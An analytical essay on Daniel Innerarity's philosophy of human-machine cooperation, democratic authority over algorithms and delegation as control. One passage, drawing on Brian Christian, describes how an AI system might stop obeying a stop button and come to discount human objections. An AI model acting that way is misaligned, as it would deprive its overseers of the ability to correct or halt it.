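# Daniel Innerarity on cooperation between humans and machines instead of replacement

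## What does Innerarity propose in place of the question whether machines will replace us?

Daniel Innerarity, a Spanish political philosopher who holds the Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the European University Institute in Florence, proposes asking how people and machines should work together and who keeps the authority to decide. He considers asking which of them will win a poor way to start, because they are good at different things and are already part of the same systems.

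Innerarity sets out his proposal most fully in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), "A Critical Theory of Artificial Intelligence". He wrote most of the book while holding the Florence chair and finished it in Theodor Adorno's old office at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, home of the school of critical theory that the title refers to. Three of its fourteen chapters contain the proposal: the sixth (on automation), the seventh (on machines) and the ninth (on control). He had worked toward it in shorter pieces, including *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2024), a report that builds on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

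Four terms recur. Substitution means that a machine takes over a task or decision from a person, who no longer takes part in it. Cooperation means that people and machines contribute different abilities to one task, under an arrangement that fixes who does what and who decides. Hybridization is the view that people and machines are joined in common systems but remain different. The human-machine ecosystem (*ecosistema humanos-máquinas*) is Innerarity's name for the shared environment in which people and machines act and shape each other.

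Humans and machines can belong to the same human-machine ecosystem without cooperating. If a bank's software refuses loans without any clerk looking at them, that is substitution. The bank, its customers and its software still belong to a human-machine ecosystem, just as much as they would if a clerk made the decision with the software's help.

### A logic of replacement

Innerarity sees automation as continuous with the history of politics. Hobbes described the state as an automaton, and the historian Jon Agar has traced the roots of the computer to public administration, where officials counted, classified and followed fixed procedures long before they had machines to do it. An ordinary tool leaves the decision with its user, but Innerarity argues that the automation of so many political decisions now follows, "to a certain extent", a different logic. He calls it a logic of replacement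 (*lógica de remplazo*), in which people give up deciding and machines become able to decide for themselves.

Innerarity calls the growing transfer of human decisions to AI its fundamental problem, a large concession from a philosopher of cooperation. Agar had compared government computers to a peripheral nervous system, and Innerarity asks whether they can, and should, become the central one. Urteaga (2026), in *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, lists self-executing contracts, automatic negotiation, wealth advice and robotic surgery among the sixth chapter's examples of this transfer. Innerarity gave a harsher example in an interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*. He says that in the Netherlands an algorithm mistook an error by migrants with poor Dutch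 for fraud, and the benefits system denied them benefits. He thinks a human official would have seen at once what had happened.

Innerarity does not want to prevent every substitution. In the book he leaves open whether not having to decide can sometimes be an advantage. He is more definite about work. In an interview for the magazine *Ethic*, he told Silverio (2025) that people should talk about tasks rather than jobs, because each job contains many tasks and machines will take over some of them. This is often good news when those tasks are hard and repetitive. Whether it leads to less work, shared out better, depends on reorganising roles and on democratic debate about the conflicts that will follow.

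Innerarity both describes how people and machines interact and recommends how they should, and he does not always keep the two apart. He says that people and machines already shape each other, and that some of what is happening is replacement. He recommends that societies work out which activities call for computers and which call for people, and build their institutions accordingly. If they get that distinction right, he told Silverio, they can create an ecosystem that benefits us. Cooperation in this sense still has to be built, against a tendency that he describes as running partly towards replacement.

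### From the rebellion of the machines to a shared ecosystem

The seventh chapter is subtitled "the new technological social contract". As Urteaga summarises it, this contract would cover the relation between people and the robots, algorithms and automatic decision systems around them. Drawing it up requires knowing how humans resemble machines and how they differ. Innerarity starts from the fear of a machine rebellion, then moves to the wish to recover human control, then to a position beyond both control and submission, and finally to the question of what people and machines are to each other.

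Innerarity complains that science fiction has taught people to imagine a machine rebellion as a gigantic ethical battle between two camps. He prefers to speak of interaction. He told Silverio that algorithms learn as well as they do because they interact with people, and that a purely mechanical device applied to passive subjects would have nothing to learn from. The two camps are therefore not independent of each other, but their relation can still be harmful. Innerarity says in the same answer that the interaction contains asymmetries that bring domination, exclusion and a lack of reflection.

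AI is not the only source of the wish to take back control. In *Las máquinas, las instituciones y la democracia* (2023), Innerarity starts from the fact that a complex world forces people to place more trust in machines and algorithms, and also in experts, institutions, elites and representatives. Often that trust is unwarranted. When it breaks, people want to do without intermediaries altogether, check information for themselves and regain control. By grouping algorithms with representatives, he makes the demand for full human control look less harmless than it sounds, because the impulse to overrule a machine closely resembles the impulse to bypass a parliament.

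Innerarity looks for a third position, beyond both "the illusion of control" and "the renunciation of control", a phrase he takes from the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny. He wants the digital world to stay within human understanding, scale and direction, but without a form of subjection that would ruin its usefulness. His chapters on automation and control discuss how one can delegate a decision and still govern it. He illustrates the position with the British "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which limited vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. At that speed, people and machines could keep pace with each other. Safer cars and better rules later made this unnecessary, which showed that human control of a vehicle had never depended on keeping it to walking pace.

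The comparison is a good argument about what control consists of, but it is less comforting about timing. Parliament did not drop the walking escort until 1896, so Britain had three decades to learn about motor traffic before there was much of it. Innerarity himself says that it took years for people to understand the risks. The comparison can't show whether AI will allow anything like as much time.

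He then compares three views of the relation between humans and machines. On the first, there is no real difference between them. Innerarity thinks that much of the fear of replacement comes from this view. In a lecture in Santiago reported by ECLAC (2024), the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, he said that people overrate the intelligence of machines and underrate their own, and that "above all" they assume both are moving in the same direction and doing the same things. Machines could overtake people only if that assumption were true. If the two intelligences differ in nature, as he holds, a machine can improve enormously without coming any closer to doing what people do. The rest of his argument depends on this point, which is partly an empirical claim about abilities and so can't be established by a definition of intelligence alone.

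The second view treats humans and machines as strictly different and separate. Innerarity agrees that they differ but rejects the separation, which leaves the third view, hybridization. His best support for it comes from the history of tools.

### Co-evolution

In the article *Hacia un mundo de humanos y máquinas* ("Towards a World of Humans and Machines"), Innerarity argues that the tools people make have always shaped them. Over thousands of years, the houses, crops, domestic animals and societies that our ancestors created became part of the environment in which their descendants had to survive, and some human abilities and bodily traits evolved in response to these selective pressures. He calls this co-evolution and connects it with the archaeologist Ian Hodder's notion of entanglement, the mutual dependence between people and their things.

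Innerarity borrows the term "digital creationism" from the computer scientist Edward Lee, who uses it for the mistaken belief that engineers design technology from the top down and control what comes of it. He counters this belief with an example from the French philosopher Alain, in which fishermen copy the boats that come back. A badly made boat sinks after a few trips and nobody copies it, so over the generations one could say that the sea designs the boats. Software evolves in a similar way when developers keep what users adopt and drop the rest.

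If this is right, the question "will they replace us?" wrongly assumes that humans and machines are both finished. Humans are already partly a product of earlier machines. Urteaga quotes the chapter as aiming for an ecosystem in which the limits of humanity will inevitably shift. Co-evolution explains why the shift is called inevitable, since those limits have moved before.

But the argument doesn't fully support the proposal, because mutual shaping is compatible with both harm and replacement. Parasites and hosts co-evolve too, and horses and people shaped each other for thousands of years before tractors replaced the horses. ECLAC reports Innerarity as saying that the point is to generate an ecosystem "in which we mutually benefit each other", but mutual benefit is a goal he has added to the biology. It may be an excellent goal, but nothing in the history of tools guarantees it. This is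 one more reason to read cooperation as his recommendation rather than his forecast.

### Why he rejects a moratorium

Innerarity sees three possible responses to the transfer of decisions to AI: pause the technology, subject it to ethical codes, or examine it politically. He chooses the third because he thinks a moratorium would restrain the technology too much and ethical codes too little. A search engine, for example, could be transparent and free of discrimination, and so pass any ethical test, while a single private company still controlled the public's access to information.

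He was referring to the moratorium proposed in the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published in March 2023. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Innerarity replied in the French journal *Esprit* with *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), which he reworked for the introduction to the book.

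Several of his objections are practical. States compete over technology, so he finds a binding and enforceable rule "unimaginable", and dominant companies have no motive to accept a halt that could make them lose their position. Those who already had large language models would gain from a halt. Training might continue in secret, and work that had been largely open would become opaque. He also asks whether research or its applications should stop, and in which fields, given what AI could do for medicine or for saving energy. His worry about secrecy is serious, though OpenAI had already declined to disclose how it built GPT-4. The question about medicine mostly doesn't apply, because the signatories had asked for a halt to the training of the very largest models, not to AI research in general.

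His main objection to a pause in the book is that it would avoid some risks by making others worse, because current systems have many faults and delaying better ones is dangerous. The point is fair, but it needs an estimate of the risks of pausing and of not pausing, and he gives neither.

Innerarity introduces his idea of cooperation alongside another objection to the call for a moratorium. In the *Esprit* article, he writes that the call describes a fictional world, because it treats a victory of artificial over human intelligence as possible and then suggests that six months of technical adjustment could prevent it. Such a small remedy doesn't fit so grave a threat. On the view that the two intelligences differ in kind, there is no contest to lose, and talk of one exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from the problems they already cause.

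The signatories had an answer to the second half of this criticism. They wanted the six months to draw up shared safety protocols, which would begin to address the problem without solving it. Innerarity himself undercuts the first half when he adds, in the 2025 version, that AI does not have to surpass us to pose problems that need tackling. He is right, and it follows that a person can want more time without believing in any victory of the machines. The charge of exaggeration is also weaker now, because AI systems have become far more capable than those he was writing about in 2023.

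Innerarity argues instead that regulation, research and criticism have to go on alongside AI development and in conversation with the developers. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must mend their ship on the open sea because they cannot bring it into port. He told UOC that the aim is AI whose entire life cycle involves explicit human intervention, including political intervention. He does credit the signatories with making a wide public notice that something important was at stake.

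### The calls of 2026

Three years later, many of the people who build the systems are also asking for a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

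Some of Innerarity's objections to the 2023 letter do not apply to Amodei's plan. The plan specifies what should wait and for how long, and placing evaluators inside the laboratories at least partly addresses the fear of secret training. The wait would recur with each big advance, so it is not presented as a one-time solution. Innerarity had seen no reason to expect the head of a dominant company to ask for a slowdown, but Amodei is doing so, though he wants a law for all frontier laboratories rather than a voluntary sacrifice by one. Someone who doubts that AI will defeat human intelligence could still support the measures out of concern that models may improve faster than people can test them.

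Innerarity's other objections still apply. International enforcement is as hard as he said, and rules that leading companies help to write may well favor those companies. He also warned that success in building AI does not make someone an authority on the future, which applies to the 1,100 employees as much as to the signatories of 2023.

The harder problem for Innerarity comes from his own account of time. He told Silverio that the old debate between right and left has given way to one between haste and deliberation, and that democrats must fight technological accelerationism. He also finds the gap between fast technology and slow regulation increasingly worrying. By his count, the European Union's AI Act took four years to pass, with two more to put it into practice, and he does not think such procedures can go much faster, because so many parties have to agree. If deliberation cannot speed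 up and development must not slow down, the gap stays open, and people have to hope that problems build up more slowly than they can fix them.

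## What are humans and machines each supposed to do better?

Cooperation in Innerarity's sense works only if people and machines are good at different things. If machines did everything better, we would need reasons other than people's abilities to keep them involved.

In the Santiago lecture, as ECLAC reports it, Innerarity said that machines decide well when data are plentiful, the inputs and desired outputs are clear, the answer is one of two, and circumstances stay stable. When data are scarce, the objective is unclear or the problem is ambiguous, "we humans have to do it". He told Silverio much the same, saying that machines do excellently on well-structured problems and people do better on "wild" ones, which have little data, a lot of ambiguity and many possible solutions. He added that machines can be faster at routine tasks but help little with creative and inductive ones.

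In *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity (2020) recalls a 1960s debate between researchers such as John McCarthy, who imagined machines that could replace people, and others such as J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment human intelligence. He then reports a more moderate answer, in which machines handle pattern-finding, statistical reasoning, very large data sets and routine cases, while people set the objectives, make value judgements and sort out ambiguous information.

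On the human side of that list, sorting out ambiguous information is an ability, and one can test whether a machine has it. Setting objectives is closer to a job that somebody holds. A machine could become very good at proposing objectives without being given that job, and a person can hold the job and do it badly. Most of what Innerarity says here concerns abilities, so it can be tested.

### Seven features of human knowledge

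In the book's first chapter, Innerarity names seven features that he considers specific to human knowledge: common sense, reflexivity, implicit knowledge, inexactness, learning, economy and bodily intelligence. He gives inexactness the most space, about ten pages.

Innerarity told UOC that common sense is the ability to grasp the context of a situation and fill gaps in incomplete information. It relies on implicit knowledge, which people have but cannot state, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Inexactness means using vague categories where a formal procedure would require precise ones. Reflexivity is the ability to question one's own aims. He told Silverio that people would lose their ability to innovate without it.

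In his articles, Innerarity discusses learning and economy together when he claims that people can manage with very little data. His argument about politics leaves out bodily intelligence and draws on the other six.

### The argument against a takeover

Innerarity makes that argument in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, which appeared online in 2023, before its journal issue. The paper's main headings reappear in the last chapter of the book.

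Innerarity's thesis is weaker than his title. By "epistemically impossible" he means that if an AI system took over, it would not be because it made better decisions. A government could still hand its central decisions to an AI system tomorrow. In his view, that could only be "an inappropriate substitution", and it would lead to bad decisions on the central issues of politics.

Innerarity says algorithms decide easily with "if… then" decision trees, in which each input leads to a definite output. A tree for housing grants, for instance, might check whether an applicant's income is below a limit, then whether there are children in the household, and end in a yes or a no. Such a procedure treats the world as a set of facts that fit binary categories. Its logic can be flawless even when the categories suit the case badly because the context is missing. He grants that people make many errors,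 but says they are in principle better at understanding different contexts.

On his account, politics consists largely of the problems that such a procedure handles worst. The evidence is open to dispute, the goals are contested, and people often disagree about what the problem is. A city with many empty flats may have a housing shortage, a tourism problem or a quarrel over property rights, and each description calls for different data. An algorithm can calculate within a given description but cannot settle which one the city should adopt.

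He then adds contingency, the fact that political arrangements could always be different. He writes that a decision is political when it is still unclear what to do after people have found out everything they can, consulted the experts and used every available data technique. Somebody has to decide anyway, and others can challenge and reverse the decision. More computing power would not help, because the difficulty is not a lack of information.

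This is why he regards pluralism, criticism and the review of past agreements primarily as safeguards against error and secondarily as moral commitments. He grounds the legitimacy of democratic decisions separately, in popular authorisation. He calls algorithms a great tool for problems that require a lot of data or a precise measurement of preferences and impacts. But he argues that if AI cannot take over democracy, people should not expect exorbitant benefits from AI either.

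### Rules and binary answers

Innerarity submitted the paper in July 2022, nearly five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its description of AI fits an older kind of program. A language model is a large network of numerical weights, not a set of "if… then" rules that someone wrote about housing or cats. Training adjusts those weights over an enormous amount of text until the network predicts the next word well. When someone uses the model, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words based on all the text before them, so it uses the context that the decision tree left out.

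Innerarity was aware of the difference. In the book's introduction, he writes that learning systems adapt rather than follow preprogrammed rules, and he worries that this makes it harder to identify who is responsible. Yet he keeps the old conclusion in the last chapter, where Urteaga quotes him as saying that there are things AI cannot do "because it is not capable".

His point about binary logic has a similar weakness, because a system that stores everything as zeros and ones isn't restricted to yes-or-no answers. Computers can store the shades of grey in a photograph of fog this way. When an automated decision is a yes or no, the institution usually needs it to be. A benefits office must either pay or not pay, and its human clerks face the same choice. Members of parliament can handle ambiguity and still vote for or against a bill.

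One can argue that humans and machines have complementary abilities without assuming that all computers follow explicit instructions. Delgado Rojo (2023), in *El saber en la época de su reproductibilidad técnica*, follows the anthropologist Philippe Descola in distinguishing classical programs, which receive an explicit list of instructions, from neural networks, whose connections form in response to stimuli. He still thinks that human and artificial intelligence differ in kind, and he illustrates this with memory. People remember ordered, structured material well but literal detail poorly, while a technical memory stores huge volumes of detail exactly but does not register order. The two can therefore help each other without competing.

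This is a clear case of complementarity, and it fits a hard disk perfectly but a language model much less well. Without a database to consult, a language model reproduces structure fluently but often gets the literal details wrong, which on this account is typical of humans. Delgado Rojo can answer this objection well, because he thinks people should decide how to use AI according to how it works now and what their own abilities are now. The division of labour would then need to be redrawn whenever either changes.

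### Common sense and the frame problem

When UOC asked Innerarity for the single key difference between human and artificial intelligence, he chose common sense. Machines don't have it, he said, and "everything has to be spelled out for them". The interview went online in 2026, though he may have given it in 2025, since its introduction describes the book as published "this year". Language models were already in wide use by 2025.

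The claim is wrong as a description of those models. Someone can ask one for a dinner idea for a mother who had a tooth out that morning and get soup rather than steak, without having mentioned chewing. Older and more systematic evidence comes from a test proposed by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Working out what "it" refers to takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "big". By about 2020 the best language models answered roughly nine in ten of these correctly. A short test with two possible answers per question can't establish common sense in general, but the results show that these models don't need everything spelled out.

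Models lack something closer to restraint. An old program stopped when it was missing a fact it needed. A language model often supplies the fact itself, and sometimes invents it. Common sense includes noticing when a gap is too large to fill, and there is a stronger case that people are better at this, although many of them also invent things to fill gaps. Innerarity put it more accurately when he told Silverio that machines are not very reliable when a solution calls for empathy, common sense or a view of the whole. Reliability is a matter of degree, however, and it can improve.

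Innerarity's deeper reason for expecting trouble is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons from explicit statements has to work out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a robot moves a cup, the program must infer that the walls keep their colour and the door stays shut, and the list of such non-effects is endless. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Innerarity cites, widened this into the question of how any thinker can pick out what is relevant without first considering everything. Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. Its designers have programmed it to work out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that the walls will not change colour.

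Innerarity concludes from this that AI cannot define every possible scenario as relevant or irrelevant. That is true, but people can't do it either, so it doesn't distinguish them from machines. People manage because experience has taught them what usually matters. Language models work in a comparable way, since they don't go through a list of consequences and training has shaped which parts of a situation most influence their answers. This avoids the original problem without solving it, and it may fail in unfamiliar circumstances.

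Innerarity has unfamiliar circumstances in mind, because he thinks politics is defined by its readiness to take on unforeseen realities. But he doesn't compare how people and machines have performed in new situations, which he would need to do to show that people do better there. His case is stronger where people dispute what is relevant. Whether tourism is relevant to the empty flats is partly for the city to decide, so no amount of skill at spotting relevance will find the answer.

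### The child and the cat

Innerarity argues that people manage well with little information. In his example, a child can recognise a cat after seeing only two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. He says people became good at making decisions without much information because, for most of their history, they had to survive where it was scarce.

The example fit the image classifiers of the 2010s, which typically learned a category from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures. A model that has finished its general training can often pick up a new category, or the use of an invented word, from one or two examples in the user's request. OpenAI's researchers therefore titled their 2020 paper on GPT-3 "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners".

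A defender of Innerarity will reply that such a model has already trained on a vast amount of material. The child has also been seeing the world for a year or two before anyone shows it the pictures. Even if earlier learning counts for both, the child needs far less material, because large language models train on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. The cat example therefore still holds as a claim about how much material it takes to become competent.

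Innerarity needs the example to support a claim about deciding, though, and for that purpose what the learner took in beforehand matters much less. A health ministry with three reported cases of a new disease wants good advice about those cases, and it makes little difference how many books its adviser had to read first. The example also doesn't involve contested goals, since everyone agrees that the animal in the picture is a cat. Being good at working with scarce data is weak evidence of being good at handling disputed aims, which is a different difficulty.

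Innerarity says people can benefit from technologies that process huge amounts of data "without having to sacrifice" their special ability to make decisions when data are scarce. He thinks they will still need that ability because some situations, especially in politics, will remain unclear however much data there is.

This fits awkwardly with his own account of co-evolution, in which tools change the people who use them. If people learned to decide on little data because data was scarce, having plenty of it could weaken that ability. Their genes will hardly change in a few decades, but they can fall out of practice within one career. Delgado Rojo describes a precedent in which writing took over the verbatim storage of words, so people no longer had to memorise them and could turn to innovation and abstract thought. He treats this as a change of function and not simply as a loss, and it was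 probably very beneficial. Even so, people who stop memorising long texts do become worse at it. They will keep their skill at deciding on little data only if their work still gives them occasion to use it, and Innerarity's evolutionary account can't guarantee that.

### A discovery about 3-SAT

"A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) presents an algorithm published by Anthropic. An internal version of the company's model Claude had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This result makes it harder to say what machines are good at.

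3-SAT is a logic problem that starts from a list of conditions, each joining three statements with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether the statements can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every condition. With n statements there are 2ⁿ possible choices. For a hundred statements that number has 31 digits, so trying them all is hopeless. Researchers had found faster methods, but in the worst case the exponent still grew in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, and many results in computer science were based on it. In the title, "o(n)" stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An algorithm whose exponent grows this slowly makes the hypothesis false. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in the same month, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in "The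 Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that this refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

At first glance, this is what Innerarity would predict, because few problems are more formal than 3-SAT. Its variables are binary, and a proposed algorithm either works within the stated time or doesn't.

But discovering a new way to solve all 3-SAT problems is a different task from solving a given one. Claude had no table of inputs and outputs to follow, and a widely used assumption was misleading. Finding a new method in those conditions is creative work by any ordinary standard, so the result is strong evidence against Innerarity's claim to Silverio that machines help little with creative tasks. It also weakens his point in Santiago, as reported by ECLAC, that digital technologies are designed to feed off data from the past, because Claude learned from existing mathematics and produced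 something that mathematics did not contain.

The result doesn't weaken his claim about politics. Computer scientists had agreed long before on what would count as a solution to this problem and how to check one, but the residents of the city with the empty flats have no such agreement. The useful distinction therefore seems to be whether a problem has an agreed test of success, rather than whether it requires creativity or how much data is available. Innerarity comes close to this distinction when he writes that machines struggle with problems that depend on "the definition of the problem, rather than the implementation of a solution".

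### Does the limit lie in the technology?

Innerarity has a reply to all such evidence. He writes in the 2023 paper that the limit comes from what the technology is, "whatever its evolutionary state", so some functions will never suit it. If he is right, nothing a new model can do would be evidence against his view.

Innerarity has not always put it so firmly. In the 2020 article, he asked which properties of human intelligence AI had "not yet" managed to imitate, and spoke of limits that "we are trying to overcome". In his report for UNESCO, he calls any position on AI and democracy, including his own, "subject to revision in light of technological innovations". But in *Defence and criticism of algorithmic governance* (2024), he concludes that human decision-making is inevitable "in any technological environment". These statements are compatible if the first two concern what machines can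 do and the last concerns the need for somebody to decide, but the 2023 paper conflates the two.

Innerarity assumes a limit on what machines will be able to do, but doesn't show that it exists. A claim about every future system has to rest on a property that all of them must have. He proposed reasoning by fixed rules over binary categories, but language models already don't reason this way, even though the computers running them carry out exact instructions. Those instructions don't show that a model can't cope with ambiguity, just as the fact that a neuron, at a low enough level, either fires or does not doesn't show that people can't.

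The argument from contingency is better, because it doesn't depend on the technology. If people know everything relevant and the choice is still open, there is no right answer for a machine to find, but people can't find one either. Innerarity says that people are better suited to such decisions, and he predicts "a series of bad decisions" if machines take them over. Both claims require some way of telling good political decisions from bad ones. If there is one, how well machines decide is an empirical matter, and they may improve. Without one, human aptitude can't be the reason people should decide.

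Innerarity offers a partial answer in the UOC interview, where he borrows an idea from Spinoza. People are unlikely to keep making the same mistakes unanimously, and democracy makes this even less likely. The human advantage here comes from many people disagreeing and correcting one another, so no individual has to be cleverer than a machine. A government that used one model for everything would repeat that model's errors everywhere, even if the model made better decisions than any minister. Innerarity also observes that human biases are very different from algorithmic ones, which gives each side a chance to catch errors the other misses.

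This version of the argument doesn't assume that machines lack common sense, so it could still hold if models improve. It is a good reason to keep many people involved in public decisions, but not yet to give them the last word, because several sufficiently different models might correct one another too.

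## Who keeps the authority to decide, and how?

Innerarity also appeals to democratic legitimacy to argue that people should make the final decisions. In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* ("Defence and criticism of algorithmic governance"), he writes that the ultimate argument for democracy is "not epistemic but decisional" (Innerarity, 2024). He believes that democracies make better decisions than the alternatives, but thinks their legitimacy comes from the citizens' power to decide, whether they use it well or badly.

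Innerarity counts algorithmic governance, in which automated systems make public decisions wholly or partly, as democratic only when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act. A government could learn from people's digital traces what each of them wants and still lack their collective authorisation. Good results would not replace that authorisation either, because on his view human authority does not rest on human ability. If a city let a model draw up its budget for ten years, and everyone agreed afterwards that the schools and buses had never been better, the residents would still have grounds for complaint because nobody had asked them.

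This argument holds however good AI becomes, so it is much safer than his claims about common sense. It also permits more delegation than one might expect. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and on the same principle they could let a model do it. But they could not hand over the power permanently because, Innerarity says, a people that cannot supervise or control algorithmic decisions in some way does not govern itself.

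Someone who judges governments only by their results will not be persuaded. If a machine would run the hospitals better and save thousands of lives, they would say that insisting on authorisation puts procedure ahead of those lives. Innerarity could reply that voters are free to authorise the machine, so the lives would be lost only if they refused. If they did refuse, his principle would commit him to accepting that loss. He knows that more people are judging governments by results alone. He told UOC that he had met well-educated democrats who were starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all", and that political systems would have to deliver better results as well as defend their procedures.

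### Goals and means

In Innerarity's division of work, algorithms are useful for reaching goals that somebody has already set, while citizens and their representatives set the goals and can always reopen them. His example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It can satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, or it can aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and a city that wants some of each must decide how much of one to give up for the other. Once it has decided, an algorithm can work out the assignment far better than clerks could. *El gobierno de los algoritmos*, a shorter version of the article, defines political questions in the strict sense as those that only value judgements can resolve.

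But the means also involve value judgements. In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*, Innerarity (2023) discusses COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Its defenders said it treated black and white people alike, because those with similar scores reoffended at similar rates. Its critics said it was biased, because it wrongly classed black people as dangerous more often than white people.

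Both can be right at once, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. The program catches 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second would not reoffend, such a person's chance of being wrongly flagged is 20% in the first group and 5% in the second. As long as the predictions are imperfect and the groups reoffend at different rates, the designer can equalize these chances only by giving up one of the other two equalities.

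Somebody has to choose which equality matters most. Innerarity says this choice, which is easily mistaken for a technical setting, is political and belongs in public debate. In the 2024 article he also concedes that ends and means condition each other. He gives this point only a few lines, but it deserves more, because it means that a parliament can't set a goal such as "predict reoffending fairly" and leave the rest to the engineers. If citizens are to keep authority over the goals, they also need authority over some of the details of the software.

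### Delegation as a form of control

Nobody can follow all those details in person, so in the book's ninth chapter Innerarity explains how people can hand over a decision and still govern it. Urteaga summarises the chapter in three steps. First, people delegate more and more decisions to artefacts. They then want to control what they have delegated, but this control has limits and unwanted consequences. Finally, Innerarity asks how far, and under what conditions, delegation can itself count as control.

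*Controlling the desire for control* (Innerarity, 2022), an earlier version of the chapter, explains the second step. Innerarity takes the likeness between distrust of machines and distrust of representatives from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who relates fear of technology to political populism. Innerarity calls it very reasonable to want both technology and politicians under control, as long as people keep the benefit they delegated for. Someone who checks every sum on a calculator by hand is fully in control but loses the benefit of using the calculator.

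Political representation helps explain the third step, which sounds paradoxical at first. A resident worried about the water supply can't inspect the reservoirs or draft a water law. By voting for people who can do both, she gains influence over the water that she would not have had on her own. Delegation extends her control if she has a say in the mandate, can find out what her representatives did with it, and can take it away. An algorithm that balances the pressure in the pipes could extend her control under the same conditions.

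Unlike a politician, whose wish to be re-elected influences what she does in office, an ordinary scoring program does not change its behavior under threat of withdrawal. The threat can influence only the people who commission, build or run the program, so they have to be identifiable and have something to lose. UOC also records Innerarity's complaint that people could at least ask a bureaucrat for an explanation, while machines would struggle to give one. Language models now give fluent explanations, but these may not describe what actually produced their answers.

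The Red Flag Act's walking escort shows how people control a machine before they have worked out how to delegate. As quoted in Futility Closet's *Red Flag Laws* (2021), the law required a crew of at least three for each "locomotive", and the one with the flag had to stay at least sixty yards ahead, warn people on horses and signal to the driver. The law also covered locomotives that pulled waggons, so early traffic included heavy steam engines as well as the cars that Innerarity mentions, and the precaution was less absurd than it now sounds. The walker was a human in the loop, a person who can stop a machine before it does harm. Today brakes, driving tests, speed limits, vehicle inspections and liability rules provide most of that protection. People still control traffic, but they do much of it in advance, by deciding which vehicles may use the road and who may drive them.

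### Too many humans in the loop

In the book's introduction, Innerarity asks who decides when apparently nobody does. He has doubts about the obvious answer, which is to have a person approve each result at the end of the process. One part of the sixth chapter is headed "Too many humans in the loop", and he explains his doubts most clearly in the 2023 article on algorithmic justice.

Innerarity says that people's main bias is to believe that only algorithms are biased and that adding more humans would remove the bias. Humans forget, get tired, favour their own interests and follow their group, and it is sometimes easier to correct an algorithm than a prejudice. He also describes the opposite mistake of accepting discrimination more readily when it comes from a machine. Both mistakes excuse one side and waste the chance for people and machines to catch each other's errors.

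Innerarity adds two problems, taken from the writer Brian Christian, with systems that infer people's wishes from their interventions. While such a system is uncertain about those wishes, it has a reason to stop when interrupted, because the interruption is useful evidence. Once people's corrections have removed the uncertainty, it no longer has that reason. The system may also learn that people often misjudge what is good for them, and begin to discount their objections. A stop button is therefore of little use unless the designers make sure that the system will keep obeying it.

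The more ordinary problem in most public offices is that an official who must approve hundreds of results, with little time and no reasons given, will approve nearly all of them. The office can then say that a human decided, although the official had no real chance to decide otherwise. Having a person in the loop then makes responsibility harder to trace, because the blame falls on the person who knew least.

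### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In his UOC interview, Innerarity uses the Dutch benefits case as his example of a decision made without human judgement. He thinks a person would have spotted a mere language mistake. The official record differs from his account and reflects worse on the humans involved. A Dutch parliamentary committee investigated the affair in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), and Amnesty International examined the software in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

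From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model that learned from past cases to score the risk that an application was incorrect. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and Amnesty found that people without it received higher risk scores. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. The system showed the official the high score but not the reasons for it.

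An official could formally clear the file, but in practice had to look for a fault without knowing what the model had reacted to. Parents could not find out either. Many had made small errors, such as missing a signature or not paying part of their own contribution, and the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. It justified this with an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Some cases began with a human fraud team instead of the model. The team treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects.

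Innerarity's account is misleading in two ways. Poor Dutch can't explain the affair, since many of the parents were Dutch citizens, some with a second nationality. And officials, their managers and several judges did see the files, without understanding at once what had happened. A language error might well have been obvious to an official who knew what to look for and was free to be lenient, but these officials had neither that knowledge nor that freedom.

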